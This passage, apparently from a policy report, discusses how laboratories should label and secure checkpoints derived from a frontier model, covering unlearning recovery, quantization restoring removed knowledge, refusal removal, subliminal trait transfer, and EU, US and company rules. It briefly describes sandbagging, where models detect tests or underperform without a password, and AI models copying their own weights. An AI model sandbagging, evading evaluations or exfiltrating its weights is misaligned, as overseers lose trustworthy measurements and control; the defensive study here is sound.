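The remaining reply is to label the student by what it can do, regardless of where the answers came from. This is clearly right for misuse, since R1's students ranged from nearly as good as their teacher to barely useful, and the join would give them all the same label. But it only helps with students the laboratory controls, because an outside company will not ask the laboratory to test its model.

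Under the savings rule, the label of the laboratory's own student depends on what an outsider would spend to train a similar one. Suppose a competitor could buy 800,000 answers of 10,000 tokens each, at $25 per million tokens, for $200,000, and training might cost another $1 million. Stealing the laboratory's student, made from similar answers, would then save the competitor about $1.2 million, and the student's level for use could be public. If the laboratory guarded its interface so well that the competitor had to spend $50 million to match the student some other way, the same file would be restricted. Better protection for P's answers therefore raises the label of anything the laboratory trains on them.

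For P's secrets, a student's level can depend on the type of output it was trained on. If the laboratory trained the student only on replies like those it sells, in amounts a customer could buy, the student reveals little that customers couldn't learn, and a reviewer can lower its level for secrets. If the laboratory used P's probabilities, activations or hidden reasoning, the student should keep P's level until someone reviews it, because the laboratory never released that information. Private data that P has memorised needs a separate review in both cases.

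### Traits that pass through unrelated data

These labels rely on a reviewer being able to tell what a set of answers would teach. Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, showed that reading the answers may not be enough. They told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal, then had it continue lists of random numbers. They kept only the answers that consisted entirely of correctly formatted numbers and fine-tuned a student model on them. The student began to prefer the teacher's animal. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 nano named the owl as its favourite 12 percent of the time before fine-tuning and over 60 percent afterwards.

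Students trained on numbers from a teacher with no such instruction did not show this change, so the training format wasn't the cause. The effect also mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models, which suggests that the numbers don't contain a message that any reader could decode. Training on them shifts the student's weights in a direction that produces the effect only if the student started from nearly the same weights as the teacher. Cloud and colleagues also passed on broad misalignment through filtered numbers.

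Later work found the effect fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, reproduced it with Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B but not with Llama 3.1. The effect depended on the size of the adapter, with a preference for cats transferring best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64. It disappeared with full fine-tuning. OpenAI doesn't disclose how it fine-tunes models for customers, so Nief and colleagues couldn't check whether the same explanation applies to the original results on OpenAI's models.

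The effect also depended on the system prompt, a standing instruction that the model reads before each conversation. Nief and colleagues trained one student with a prompt that described it as ChatGPT. When asked about animals, the student mentioned wolves in 97.9 percent of its answers under that prompt, but in only 0.9 percent under Qwen's usual prompt. A reviewer who tested this student only under the usual prompt would have missed the effect.

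A laboratory that filters and reads synthetic data before release therefore has only weak evidence that the data is harmless. A better test is to fine-tune a student model from the same family as the teacher, using adapters of several sizes, and question it under several system prompts, including the one in the training data. A second student, trained on numbers from an ordinary version of the teacher, serves as a control.

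The danger is greatest inside the laboratory, because most student models, adapters and chat versions there descend from P. The same file is less dangerous to an outsider whose model has a different base, so data that is safe to publish may be unsafe for the laboratory's own training runs. The language-model experiments passed on preferences and attitudes, but they don't show that a list of numbers can teach a hard skill such as breaking into a network.

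Approval can't cover a whole method of producing data, either. Nief and colleagues found that the random seed used to generate the numbers affected the result much more than the seed used in training. Even if a reviewer clears one batch, the next batch from the same teacher and instructions needs its own test.

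## Testing whether a derived model can carry a lower label

A reviewer who requires a test for every new file still has to know what a good result would prove. Suppose the laboratory changes P so that it no longer helps anyone break into computer networks, and an engineer asks to lower the new version's level for use from critical to internal. The new version fails every hacking task the testers set. Whether these failures justify a lower label depends on why they happened.

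### Refused, suppressed or never learned

The new version may still have the skill but refuse to use it, in which case someone who stole the weights could remove the refusals with a little more training.

The laboratory may instead have used unlearning, which alters a trained model so that it gives wrong or useless answers to questions it used to answer correctly. A common method, gradient difference, trains the model to get worse at a "forget set" of unwanted examples while staying good at a "retain set" of ordinary ones. Another, RMU, disturbs the model's internal activations whenever the text concerns the unwanted subject.

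Alternatively, the model may never have learned the material, because its developer kept it out of the training data. This can be true of a model that started from random weights, but not of a checkpoint that began as a copy of P, which had already learned the material.

All of these models can score zero on the same test, but they differ in how much work it takes to restore the skill. Testers therefore have to try to restore it.

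### Recovering unlearned knowledge

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, set a strict standard for removal, under which the weights after unlearning must not depend on the removed fact. For example, the World Health Organization dates from 1948, and a model that had lost this fact would have the same weights, apart from random variation, if the year had been 1949 instead. Formally, the mutual information I(U(θ); Y) is zero, where U(θ) is the weights after unlearning and Y is the answer.

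Nobody can calculate this for a real language model, so Deeb and Roger tested whether facts remained in a model's weights after unlearning. They chose multiple-choice questions whose answers don't help with one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and applied unlearning to all of them. They then retrained the model on 628 of the questions and tested it on another 157. The retraining couldn't teach the model those 157 answers, so any it recovered must still have been in the weights. As a check, they retrained a model on some of a set of invented birthdays it had never seen. It scored at most 31 percent on the rest, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing.

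For facts that Llama 3 8B had learned in its original training, the unlearned models recovered at least 88 percent of the accuracy that the ordinary model reached after the same retraining. Guessing inflates this figure somewhat. If the ordinary model scored 70 percent, a model that had lost all of this knowledge would still recover about 36 percent of that accuracy by guessing. But most of the knowledge had clearly survived all three unlearning methods, often even when Deeb and Roger made the unlearning strong enough to damage other abilities.

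Facts from a recent round of fine-tuning were easier to remove. For the invented birthdays, two of the three methods kept the recovery rate below 35 percent. But a laboratory that removes customer data it added last month may find that quantizing the model brings much of it back. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels, then made them unlearn part of that text. With methods that also protect a model's other abilities, the models kept 21 percent of the unwanted knowledge on average. After ordinary 4-bit quantization, they had 83 percent.

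Zhang and colleagues attribute this to unlearning changing each weight very little, to avoid breaking the rest of the model. Suppose the 4-bit levels are 0.005 apart, as in the earlier example, and unlearning moves a weight from 0.0212 to 0.0205. Both values round to 0.020, so quantization erases the change. Larger changes to selected parts of the model survived quantization better, but the results depended heavily on the training settings.

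Rounding can't create knowledge, so the full-precision file must already have contained the knowledge found in the 4-bit copy. A reviewer who tested only the full-precision file might still have lowered its label, and the join would then have given the 4-bit copy the same low label. A downgrade should therefore cover only the exact file the testers examined.

Research from 2026 mostly supports these results. In *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026), no method, old or new, withstood fine-tuning attacks of 200 steps. The paper offers a remedy for laboratories that keep control of their weights: save the change that unlearning made and add it again after each round of fine-tuning. This does not protect stolen weights, because a thief would skip that step. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, repeats the conclusion from other work that unlearning, like refusal training,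 mainly obscures knowledge.

Some newer methods resist retraining better. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) tests a model with 7 billion weights on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice biology questions that researchers use as a stand-in for knowledge about biological weapons. After standard unlearning, the model answered 26 percent correctly. Retraining on 60 examples raised this to 63 percent, but only to 36 percent if the developer had added the paper's protection. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) also reports strong resistance, even against an attacker who has the original model for comparison. These results are promising, but 60 examples is a very small attack, and an adversary who wanted P's skills would use more.

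### Moving to fresh weights

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether the problem comes from starting with weights that already contain the skill. They trained a small model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a second model on English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model until its outputs in both languages almost perfectly matched the English-only model's.

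When Lee and colleagues trained both models on Korean text, the formerly bilingual one learned Korean much faster. They also trained a model with random starting weights to match the same outputs, and it learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. Before the Korean training, no test of the models' answers could have told them apart, which is a serious problem for a capability rule that relies on asking a model questions.

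No laboratory would have an ideal teacher like the English-only model for P, so Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with ordinary unlearned models as teachers. Distilling these into randomly initialized models again made relearning much slower, in some cases nearly as slow as for a model that had never seen the material.

Training a student from scratch is expensive. Their cheaper version shrinks the unlearned model's weights, adds noise, and repairs the damage by distillation:

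θ_start = (1 − α)θ_unlearned + αβN

Here N is random noise, β sets its size, and α sets how much of the old model to discard. A higher α gives more resistance but needs more repair. In tests on models with only 100 million weights, the strongest setting matched a model trained on perfectly filtered data while using 60 to 80 percent of the computing. On Gemma 2 2B, the method also slowed relearning of the WMDP material, but it lowered the MMLU score by about 5 percent. Lee and colleagues suspect they distilled too little, since they used only 0.015 percent as much data as the original training.

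The order of the laboratory's work and the starting weights therefore both matter. If the laboratory first unlearns hacking from P and then distills the result into a student with random starting weights, that student is a much better candidate for a lower label than the unlearned copy of P. A student that starts from P's own weights does not have this advantage, even if both students give identical answers.

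### Leaving material out of the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without documents on potentially dangerous biology. Their stricter filter removed about 8 percent of the documents and did not measurably harm unrelated abilities. They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens. The models resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best safeguards added after training.

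One of those later safeguards was circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activity on harmful topics. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text soon undid it, but didn't raise the filtered models' scores on the dangerous subject. So an engineer who turned a circuit-broken model into a chat version could accidentally restore its ability in that subject.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many. Their attack took about 17 hours on two processors, which would cost $136 at an assumed $4 an hour per processor. Good training data may be the greater obstacle, since the WMDP team reported spending over $200,000 on its documents and questions.

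Filtering also doesn't prevent a model from using a document that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking stopped this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passages.

Later experiments suggest that filtering can be more thorough. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered out medical content by removing individual tokens rather than whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. Removing whole documents was equivalent to using about 1/30 of the compute. Both methods worked better on larger models, and *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering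 in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports a similar trend for protein models.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined filtering with training steps that push the model away from medical text. A 1-billion-weight model trained this way needed over 20 times as many medical tokens to catch up with an unfiltered model as one made with filtering alone.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) cite a finding that filtering was ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss. Filtering seems to work better for whole fields of science than for narrow topics or for habits such as toxic language. Their paper, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, leaves open whether filtering can limit a skill closely tied to a useful one. It gives the example of attack and defence in computer security, which is the laboratory's problem with P.

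Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, question how much of the resistance comes from filtering. Using little compute, they changed how the weights represent O'Brien and colleagues' models without changing the models' answers. The table shows accuracy after brief fine-tuning on WMDP-Bio.

| Model | Questions used in the fine-tuning | New questions |
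|---|---|---|
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, after the change | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |

The changed model learned its training questions as well as the unfiltered one did, but it scored worse on new questions, although those scores varied by several points between runs. The experiment used only three runs of each model, with 293 training steps rather than 10,000, so it doesn't show that filtering is useless. Rosati and colleagues present their result as a limit on what a developer can guarantee. They also construct a tiny model that contains no information about a task but learns it perfectly in one training step. So even a model that met Deeb and Roger's strict standard could relearn quickly.

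Casper and colleagues note that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. A reviewer therefore can't require proof that a skill is out of reach, but she can apply the savings rule and ask how much this file would save an adversary.

### Running a downgrade test

Suppose the laboratory unlearns hacking from P, distills the result into random weights, and wants to lower the new student's level for use from critical to internal. The reviewer should start by writing down a specific harm, such as "lets a group without an expert break into a medium-sized company's network within a month", so that the testers know which tasks to set and what kind of adversary to imitate. "Helps with hacking" is too vague to test. She should also fix the pass mark at this stage, because people find reasons to move it once they have seen the results. These tests don't cover P's secrets or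 private data.

The testers then attack the student as that group would. They fine-tune it with the money and data such a group could obtain, connect it to search and programming tools, give it manuals, and allow it many attempts.

They need two other models for comparison. The first is P, which should succeed at the tasks. If it fails, the test is too hard or too clumsy to detect the skill in any model. The second is a model that never had the skill, which should fail after the same fine-tuning. If it succeeds, the fine-tuning taught the skill, and the student's success would be little evidence that its weights had retained the skill from P.

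The choice of tasks also matters. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on WMDP-Bio, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. For hacking, the testers would do better to give the model whole tasks on a practice network than to ask it multiple-choice questions.

Next, the testers give the best public model the same fine-tuning and tools. A small test can easily make the two models look equal when they aren't. Suppose the student completes 12 of 50 tasks and the public model completes 14. The student looks slightly less dangerous, but the margin of error on the difference is about 17 percentage points, so its true success rate could be up to 13 points higher than the public model's. With 500 tasks each and the same success rates, the margin would be about 5 points.

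Finally, someone other than the engineer who asked for the lower label should decide whether to grant it. The engineer shouldn't choose the test tasks either, for the same reason that an attacker shouldn't choose what a release program publishes. The person deciding needs a record of every method the testers tried and how much effort they put into each, because the student's failure is much weaker evidence for lowering the label after an afternoon of prompting than after a month of training.

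### Why failure to find a skill is weak evidence

A test measures only what a model does during the test. In 2015, US regulators revealed that Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution while it lasted. Language models can also act differently during a test, because test questions are often tidier than real requests and training can make a model respond to the difference. An engineer can also train a model to do badly unless the prompt contains a password. Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging.

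It helps to hide the signs of a test, for example by copying tasks from real work. Fine-tuning on correct answers is a stronger check because it rewards the model for using a skill, whatever had kept it from doing so. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a model they had built to conceal certain birthdays while still giving others. Its accuracy on the concealed birthdays rose from 35 to 83 percent.

They warn that retraining could still miss facts hidden in many separate places in a model. Retraining also requires correct answers to train on, which testers may not have for the hardest tasks. Those tasks are often the ones that made P critical.

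#### Zero successes in 300 trials

Suppose the student fails all 300 independent attempts at a task. If its true success rate were 1 percent, the chance of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 percent, and a higher rate would make it even less likely. The testers can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 1 percent. After n attempts with no successes, the 95 percent limit is roughly 3/n, so lowering it to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 attempts.

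The attempts must be independent. If the testers ran 30 tasks ten times each, and the student always got the same result on the same task, they have only 30 independent results, and the limit is about 9.5 percent.

The limit also applies only to the methods the testers used. An adversary with better tools or more training data has a different success rate, which the 300 failures don't measure. If the student detected the test, all 300 attempts share the same flaw, and 3,000 more wouldn't correct it.

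Even a true success rate of 1 percent may be too high. An adversary who can tell when an attempt has worked can keep trying, and after 300 attempts the chance of at least one success is 95 percent. A low rate is more reassuring when each attempt is expensive or likely to alert the victim.

### Weighing an error against the cost of the label

The reviewer still needs an estimate of how likely it is that the student has the skill after passing the test. Let h be the probability, before testing, that an adversary could get the skill from the file, and d the probability that the test would reveal it. If the test never raises a false alarm, the probability that a file has the skill despite passing is

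q = h(1 − d) / [h(1 − d) + (1 − h)].

Suppose d is 80 percent and h is 20 percent for the student, because distillation into random weights usually doesn't transfer such skills. Then q is 0.04 / 0.84, or about 4.8 percent. For the unlearned copy of P, the recovery experiments justify a much higher h, say 90 percent, which makes q about 64 percent after the copy passes the same test. A file's ancestry therefore affects how far a reviewer should trust its test results, even under the capability rule.

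The laboratory should lower the label only if

q × L < C,

where L is the expected loss if it lowers the label and the file does have the skill, and C is the cost of keeping the label. Suppose keeping the student critical would cost $4 million in delays and extra security over its useful life. The accounts department can estimate this fairly well. L is much harder to estimate, because it depends on who might obtain the file, what they would do with it, and how much they could have done without it. The table shows the expected loss, q × L, for three values of L and three tests of different quality.

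| Chance that the test reveals the skill | q | L = $10 million | L = $50 million | L = $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11.1% | $1.1 million | $5.6 million | $56 million |
| 80% | 4.8% | $0.5 million | $2.4 million | $24 million |
| 95% | 1.2% | $0.1 million | $0.6 million | $6.2 million |

If L is $10 million, every expected loss is below $4 million, so the laboratory should lower the label even after the weakest test. If L is $500 million, it should keep the label even after the best test. The quality of the test changes the decision only in the middle column, where L is $50 million. A laboratory with the weakest test would keep the label and pay $4 million. With the 80 percent test, it would expect to pay about $2.6 million, counting the 16 percent chance that the student fails and stays critical. The better test is worth up to $1.4 million more, but only if L is close to $50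 million.

A reviewer who doesn't know whether L is $10 million or $500 million can't find out by adding test questions. She could ask security staff and outside experts for separate estimates, and keep the label if some estimates support lowering it and others don't. She could also reduce L by limiting who gets the file. L might be $10 million if the student stays on the laboratory's own computers, where staff can still restore its label, and $500 million if the laboratory publishes the file. On these figures, the same test result justifies sharing the student with staff but not releasing it to the public.

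## How laws and company policies treat derived models

Even if a reviewer lowers the student's label, outside rules may still treat the student like P. Some of these rules set duties for companies that put models on the market, while others concern theft or exports. A model can fall under one and not another.

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain which models these are and who is responsible for a modified one. The Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice for complying with the Act, includes protection against theft. California and New York have passed their own laws, and the US government briefly planned to control exports of model weights. *SL5 Standard for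 AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes a security standard on behalf of the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group.

| Rule | What it governs | What brings in a derived model |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines, for the developer's own versions | Market duties | Ancestry |
| EU guidelines, for other companies' versions | Market duties | Computing power used for the change |
| EU code of practice | Security | Capability, compared with public models |
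| California's SB 53 | Public reporting | Total computing power, including the parent's |
| New York's RAISE Act, as first passed | Safety plans and reporting | Computing power, or distillation above a set cost |
| US export category 4E091, withdrawn | Exports | Computing power, unless the weights are public |
| SL5 draft | Security | Thresholds that each organisation sets |

### The developer's own versions

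The European Commission defines a model broadly because distillation, quantisation and merging make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins. A model starts with the large pre-training run that builds its general abilities, and everything the developer later makes from it counts as the same model, so P includes both the chat fine-tune and the 4-bit copy. The law firm Orrick's summary, *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), adds that further training by the original developer never creates a new model.

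This resembles the provenance rule, but it requires the laboratory to keep P's documentation up to date and assess P's risks throughout its life, not to guard every version equally. A developer can't escape these duties by rounding the weights and renaming the file.

The distilled student is harder to classify. The guidelines list distillation among the ways to develop a model, which suggests that the student belongs to P. But a student that starts from random weights may need a large pre-training run of its own, and such a run marks the start of a new model's lifecycle. If the student counts as new, the laboratory has to check how much computation its training used. The European Commission generally treats a language model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations. By a common estimate, training takes six operations per weight per token, so a student with 10 billion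 weights would exceed that threshold after about 1.7 trillion tokens.

### One third of the original computing power

A company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the new version, and so legally responsible for it, if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission treats a modification as an indication of such a change if it used more than one third of the computing power that went into the original model.

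Suppose the laboratory trained P's trillion weights on 20 trillion tokens. The same estimate gives

6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations,

so the threshold for modifying P is 4 × 10²⁵. A partner company that fine-tunes P on 20 billion tokens uses 1.2 × 10²³ operations, a tenth of one percent of the original. To become a provider, it would have to train P on more than 6.7 trillion tokens.

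The threshold changes if the partner doesn't know how much computing P took and can't estimate it. For a model with systemic risk, the threshold is then a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, which the partner would reach after training P on about 560 billion tokens. A partner that trains P on a trillion tokens becomes a provider if the laboratory has kept that figure for P's computing secret, but not if the laboratory has shared it.

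Above the threshold, the partner's version counts as a model with systemic risk if P does, and the partner must then notify the Commission, assess the risks and protect the model. The European Commission argues that the original developer couldn't have foreseen the effects of such a large change. The partner only has to document its own modification, and the AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) repeats this limit for companies that follow it.

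Few companies are likely to reach this point. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances". It also notes that the guidelines aren't legally binding. However, the Commission has based its enforcement on them, and it has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

Computing power is a poor measure of some of the most important changes. Removing a model's refusals, for example, takes far less than a third of the computing power used to train P. The code partly covers this gap by calling for the original developer to have safeguards that can withstand fine-tuning attacks, given how it plans to release the model. On a plain reading, a series of modest changes can also stay below the threshold. If three companies in turn each add 30 percent of the computing power used to train P, none crosses the threshold, although the last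 version has had almost twice as much training as P.

How the guidelines treat a modification can also depend on who holds the weights. If the partner fine-tunes P through an online service and the laboratory keeps the weights, the change may count as the laboratory's own. A company that buys P's replies and trains its own model on them hasn't modified P, so its duties seem to depend on its own model's computing power and capabilities, however much that model learned from P.

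### Arguing for a lower classification

The AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer can contest this by showing that the model doesn't match the most advanced ones. This procedure resembles declassification, with the European Commission as the trusted downgrader.

The developer has to supply the evidence, such as benchmark results and details of the model's size and training. Its duties continue while the Commission decides. If the Commission agrees, those duties end when it informs the developer. The developer must notify the Commission again if any of the underlying facts change substantially. Safety measures are not grounds for a lower classification, so a laboratory can't cite P's refusal of dangerous requests as evidence that P has no systemic risk.

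The procedure compares a model with the most advanced models, which change over time, so a model can qualify for a lower classification because others have overtaken it. In this respect the procedure works like the savings rule. But it counts all of a developer's versions as one model, so it suits an ageing model family better than a single weak derivative of a strong parent.

The computing threshold stays fixed unless the European Commission changes it. In a statement published with the Commission's security chapter, the experts who led the drafting wrote that they had expected the systemic risk duties to apply to about 5 to 15 providers. They warned that hundreds of models might exceed the threshold within a few years. This is a legal form of label creep, caused by larger training runs rather than by joins. The experts urged the Commission to raise the threshold, add tests based on capability,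 or provide a quick, reliable way to contest a classification.

### When the EU code stops requiring security

A company that follows the code must protect its models against theft and unauthorised release. The European Commission exempts a model from this requirement if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. The reasoning is similar to that of the savings rule.

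The exemption uses a narrower definition of "model" than the guidelines do. In most of the chapter, "model" covers all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced ones and those with the fewest safeguards, but in comparisons such as this one it means a single version. The laboratory could therefore stop applying the code's security measures to the weak student while still applying them to P.

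But the exemption doesn't specify how a company should decide that one model is less capable than another. A company that compared average scores could exempt a student model that is weaker overall than a public model but better at breaking into networks. A cautious laboratory would require the student to be worse than the public model at every skill relevant to the risks in the code.

The exemption deals only with risks to the public, so the laboratory may still want to protect the student because of what it reveals about P's training methods. Comparing one version at a time also misses the risk that several exempt copies could together reveal P.

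The duty to protect a model ends when the company publishes its weights or securely deletes them. This is best read as applying to each version separately, since publishing the student leaves P secret and deleting P doesn't end the need to protect its 4-bit copy.

For models that aren't exempt, each company decides which attackers its security should stop, but the European Commission requires it to consider at least outside groups and insiders. The code defines the outside group as about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. Insiders include AI models that try to copy their own weights to another machine. Companies must encrypt stored weights, record where they keep them, and check at least every six months who has access. These measures apply to "unreleased model parameters", and the chapter doesn't set a lower standard for a derived checkpoint.

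### Similarly safe or safer models

The code also lets a company compare its model with a reference model to reduce its evaluation and reporting duties, but not its security requirements. If the model is "similarly safe or safer," the company doesn't have to arrange evaluations by independent outsiders or publish a summary of its report on the model.

The reference model must have passed the full risk assessment or have been on the market before the chapter appeared. The company must know the reference model's design and abilities well, and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The European Commission then sets three conditions for the new model:

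- The company foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher, within a negligible margin of error, on quick tests of general ability and of skills relevant to the risk.
- The company knows of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could materially increase the risk.

Suppose P has passed the full assessment and serves as the reference. Its 4-bit copy would probably meet all three conditions. A copy with refusals removed might get the same scores, but it would fail the last condition because it lacks P's safeguards. A version fine-tuned on chemistry papers could fail the test of relevant skills even if its general scores fell.

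The company makes this judgement separately for each risk, so a derivative could count as similarly safe with respect to hacking but not biological weapons. The judgement does not formally depend on whether the model was derived from the reference model. The reference can even be another company's model, provided that the company making the judgement has its weights and the other information needed for a full assessment.

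The test is weakest when two models give the same answers for different reasons. For example, an unlearned copy of P might give the same answers as a model that never had the skill. The last condition helps only if the company knows about the difference. The code requires companies to allow for uncertainty, and its rules for full evaluations include fine-tuning a model to bring out hidden abilities, but a company that relied on the quick tests alone could miss those abilities.

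### California, New York and exports

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers "frontier models" trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, so a derived model's count always includes its parent's total, unlike under the EU's one-third test. In the example above, P's first training run took 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, so a version of P fine-tuned on only a few thousand conversations is still above the threshold. A model just below the threshold can also cross it through later training.

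The law mainly requires companies to publish information. A developer must issue a transparency report before deploying a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework, including an explanation of how they protect unreleased weights. The law doesn't specify how secure each checkpoint must be.

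The definition of a frontier model doesn't mention distillation. Training the laboratory's 10-billion-weight student from random weights on 10 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10²³ operations, less than one percent of the threshold. A court might also count P's training, but the wording about modifying a "preceding foundation model" fits a fine-tune better than a student with new weights.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. It also covered models distilled from them if the distilled model's computing cost exceeded $5 million. A distilled model trained for $1 million would therefore not have been covered, whatever its capabilities. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law, so a laboratory would need to check the amended definition to know whether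 the distillation clause still applies.

Export controls restrict where a file may be sent, however securely it is stored. In January 2025, the US Department of Commerce created export category 4E091 for the unpublished weights of AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Under such a rule, a company might need a licence to send a checkpoint to its own overseas office, even over a secure connection. The department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it.

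### RAND's levels and the companies' policies

Many company policies use or resemble the five security levels in RAND's 2024 report on model weights. Each level describes the strongest attackers a system could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
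| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The outside group in the EU code closely resembles the attackers at level 3. A level describes how strong a defence is, so a company still needs a separate rule for which checkpoints get that defence.

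Anthropic has based a model's level of protection on its capabilities, and models from the same family have received different levels. In May 2025, it applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. The security measures include requiring two people to approve access to the weights and limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Claude Sonnet 4, released the same day, remained at the lower ASL-2. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 also received ASL-2 that October, when the newest Sonnet was at ASL-3.

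Anthropic's policy at the time also called for new tests as a model gradually improved. The company would reassess a model after a fourfold increase in effective computing power, or after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, so these decisions show its past practice rather than a current rule for derivatives.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* applied to distilled models and small updates if their capabilities had increased unexpectedly and significantly. It also covered major changes in how OpenAI deployed an existing model, such as releasing its weights. This helps to catch derived models that need stronger protection than their parents, but the framework doesn't include criteria for when a weaker derived model may have less.

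OpenAI faced that kind of decision in August 2025, when it released the weights of its gpt-oss models. Its researchers first fine-tuned the larger model for biology and hacking, as an adversary might. The fine-tuned model was still weaker than OpenAI's o3, which was below the company's "High" risk level. It also added little to what existing public models could do. OpenAI therefore did both things a downgrade test needs, attacking the model and comparing the result with public models, though it was judging its own product.

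Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* links dangerous capabilities to recommended security levels based on RAND's. In the first version, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Like Anthropic's former policy, this schedule accounts for the way a series of small changes can make earlier test results out of date.

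### The SL5 draft

In a March 2026 draft, Thiergart and colleagues aim for RAND's highest security level. The draft protects "covered models", those that pass capability thresholds set by their owners. It also lists these models' outputs among the assets to protect, because they "could be used to distill or reverse engineer" a model. The draft doesn't say whether a student model trained on those outputs also becomes a covered model.

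Covered models stay in isolated networks called weight enclaves, and all work that needs direct access to their weights, including fine-tuning, happens there. The main defence against theft is a physical limit on how fast data can leave. At 10 GB a day, copying P would take 200 days, but copying the 20 GB student would take two. Extending that to 200 days would require a limit of 100 MB a day, which could also block useful work. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the defence depends on covered models being much larger than the outputs that have to leave, and they require other controls where this isn't true.

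Several suggested ways to save bandwidth would also make distillation harder. An organisation can remove a model's hidden reasoning before its answers leave the enclave, or release only combined results. It can also send out a plan for an experiment and have a less capable model carry it out.

The access-control section comes closest to a system of labels, but its detailed flow rules apply only to incoming data. New data must wait in a separate area until staff and automated tools have screened it for attacks, such as poisoned training examples. These rules protect models from harmful inputs but don't control what happens to secrets computed from them. The five "sensitivity levels" in the draft apply to jobs and determine how thoroughly the organisation checks and monitors the people who hold them.

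Thiergart and colleagues mention downgrading only in a passage they quote from NIST, which refers to "trustworthy regrading mechanisms" for changing labels. They give no instructions for using one. Their draft covers measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and special hardware, and they expect later versions to add many other controls, so the omission is weak evidence of what they think about derived checkpoints.

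The draft lets "lower-risk models" run outside the enclave, but it doesn't explain how a checkpoint made from a covered model would qualify as one. Two people must already authorise sensitive operations on covered models, and for operations on weights at least one must hold the highest sensitivity level. An organisation could fill part of the gap by requiring the same approval before a derived checkpoint leaves the enclave.

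## Recording ancestry and revising labels over time

Before two people approve the release of a derived checkpoint, they need to know which files went into it. The provenance rule takes the join of those files' labels, so a gap in the record can lower the label without warning. If the laboratory loses the link between P and the distilled student, the student's only recorded input is a set of public questions, and its label becomes public. The capability rule also depends on the record, because passing a test is much weaker evidence about a copy of P than about a model that started from random weights.

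### How laboratories lose the record

An engineer might convert the chat fine-tune to GGUF, a file format for running models on ordinary computers. The usual converter reorders some rows of the weights in Llama-type models, as *modelDNA* notes, so the numbers in the new file no longer line up with those in the old one. A colleague might rename "P-chat-v3" to "test-final" and move it to a folder that doesn't mention P. A training job might save a copy to a machine's local disk every hour, then crash and leave the last copy there. RAND recommends storing weights on secure servers rather than local devices, which would prevent some of these stray copies.

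Training data is the hardest to trace. A file of 800,000 questions and answers could have come from P, a public model or a contractor, and nothing in the text identifies the author, so any student model trained on it may have an unknown parent.

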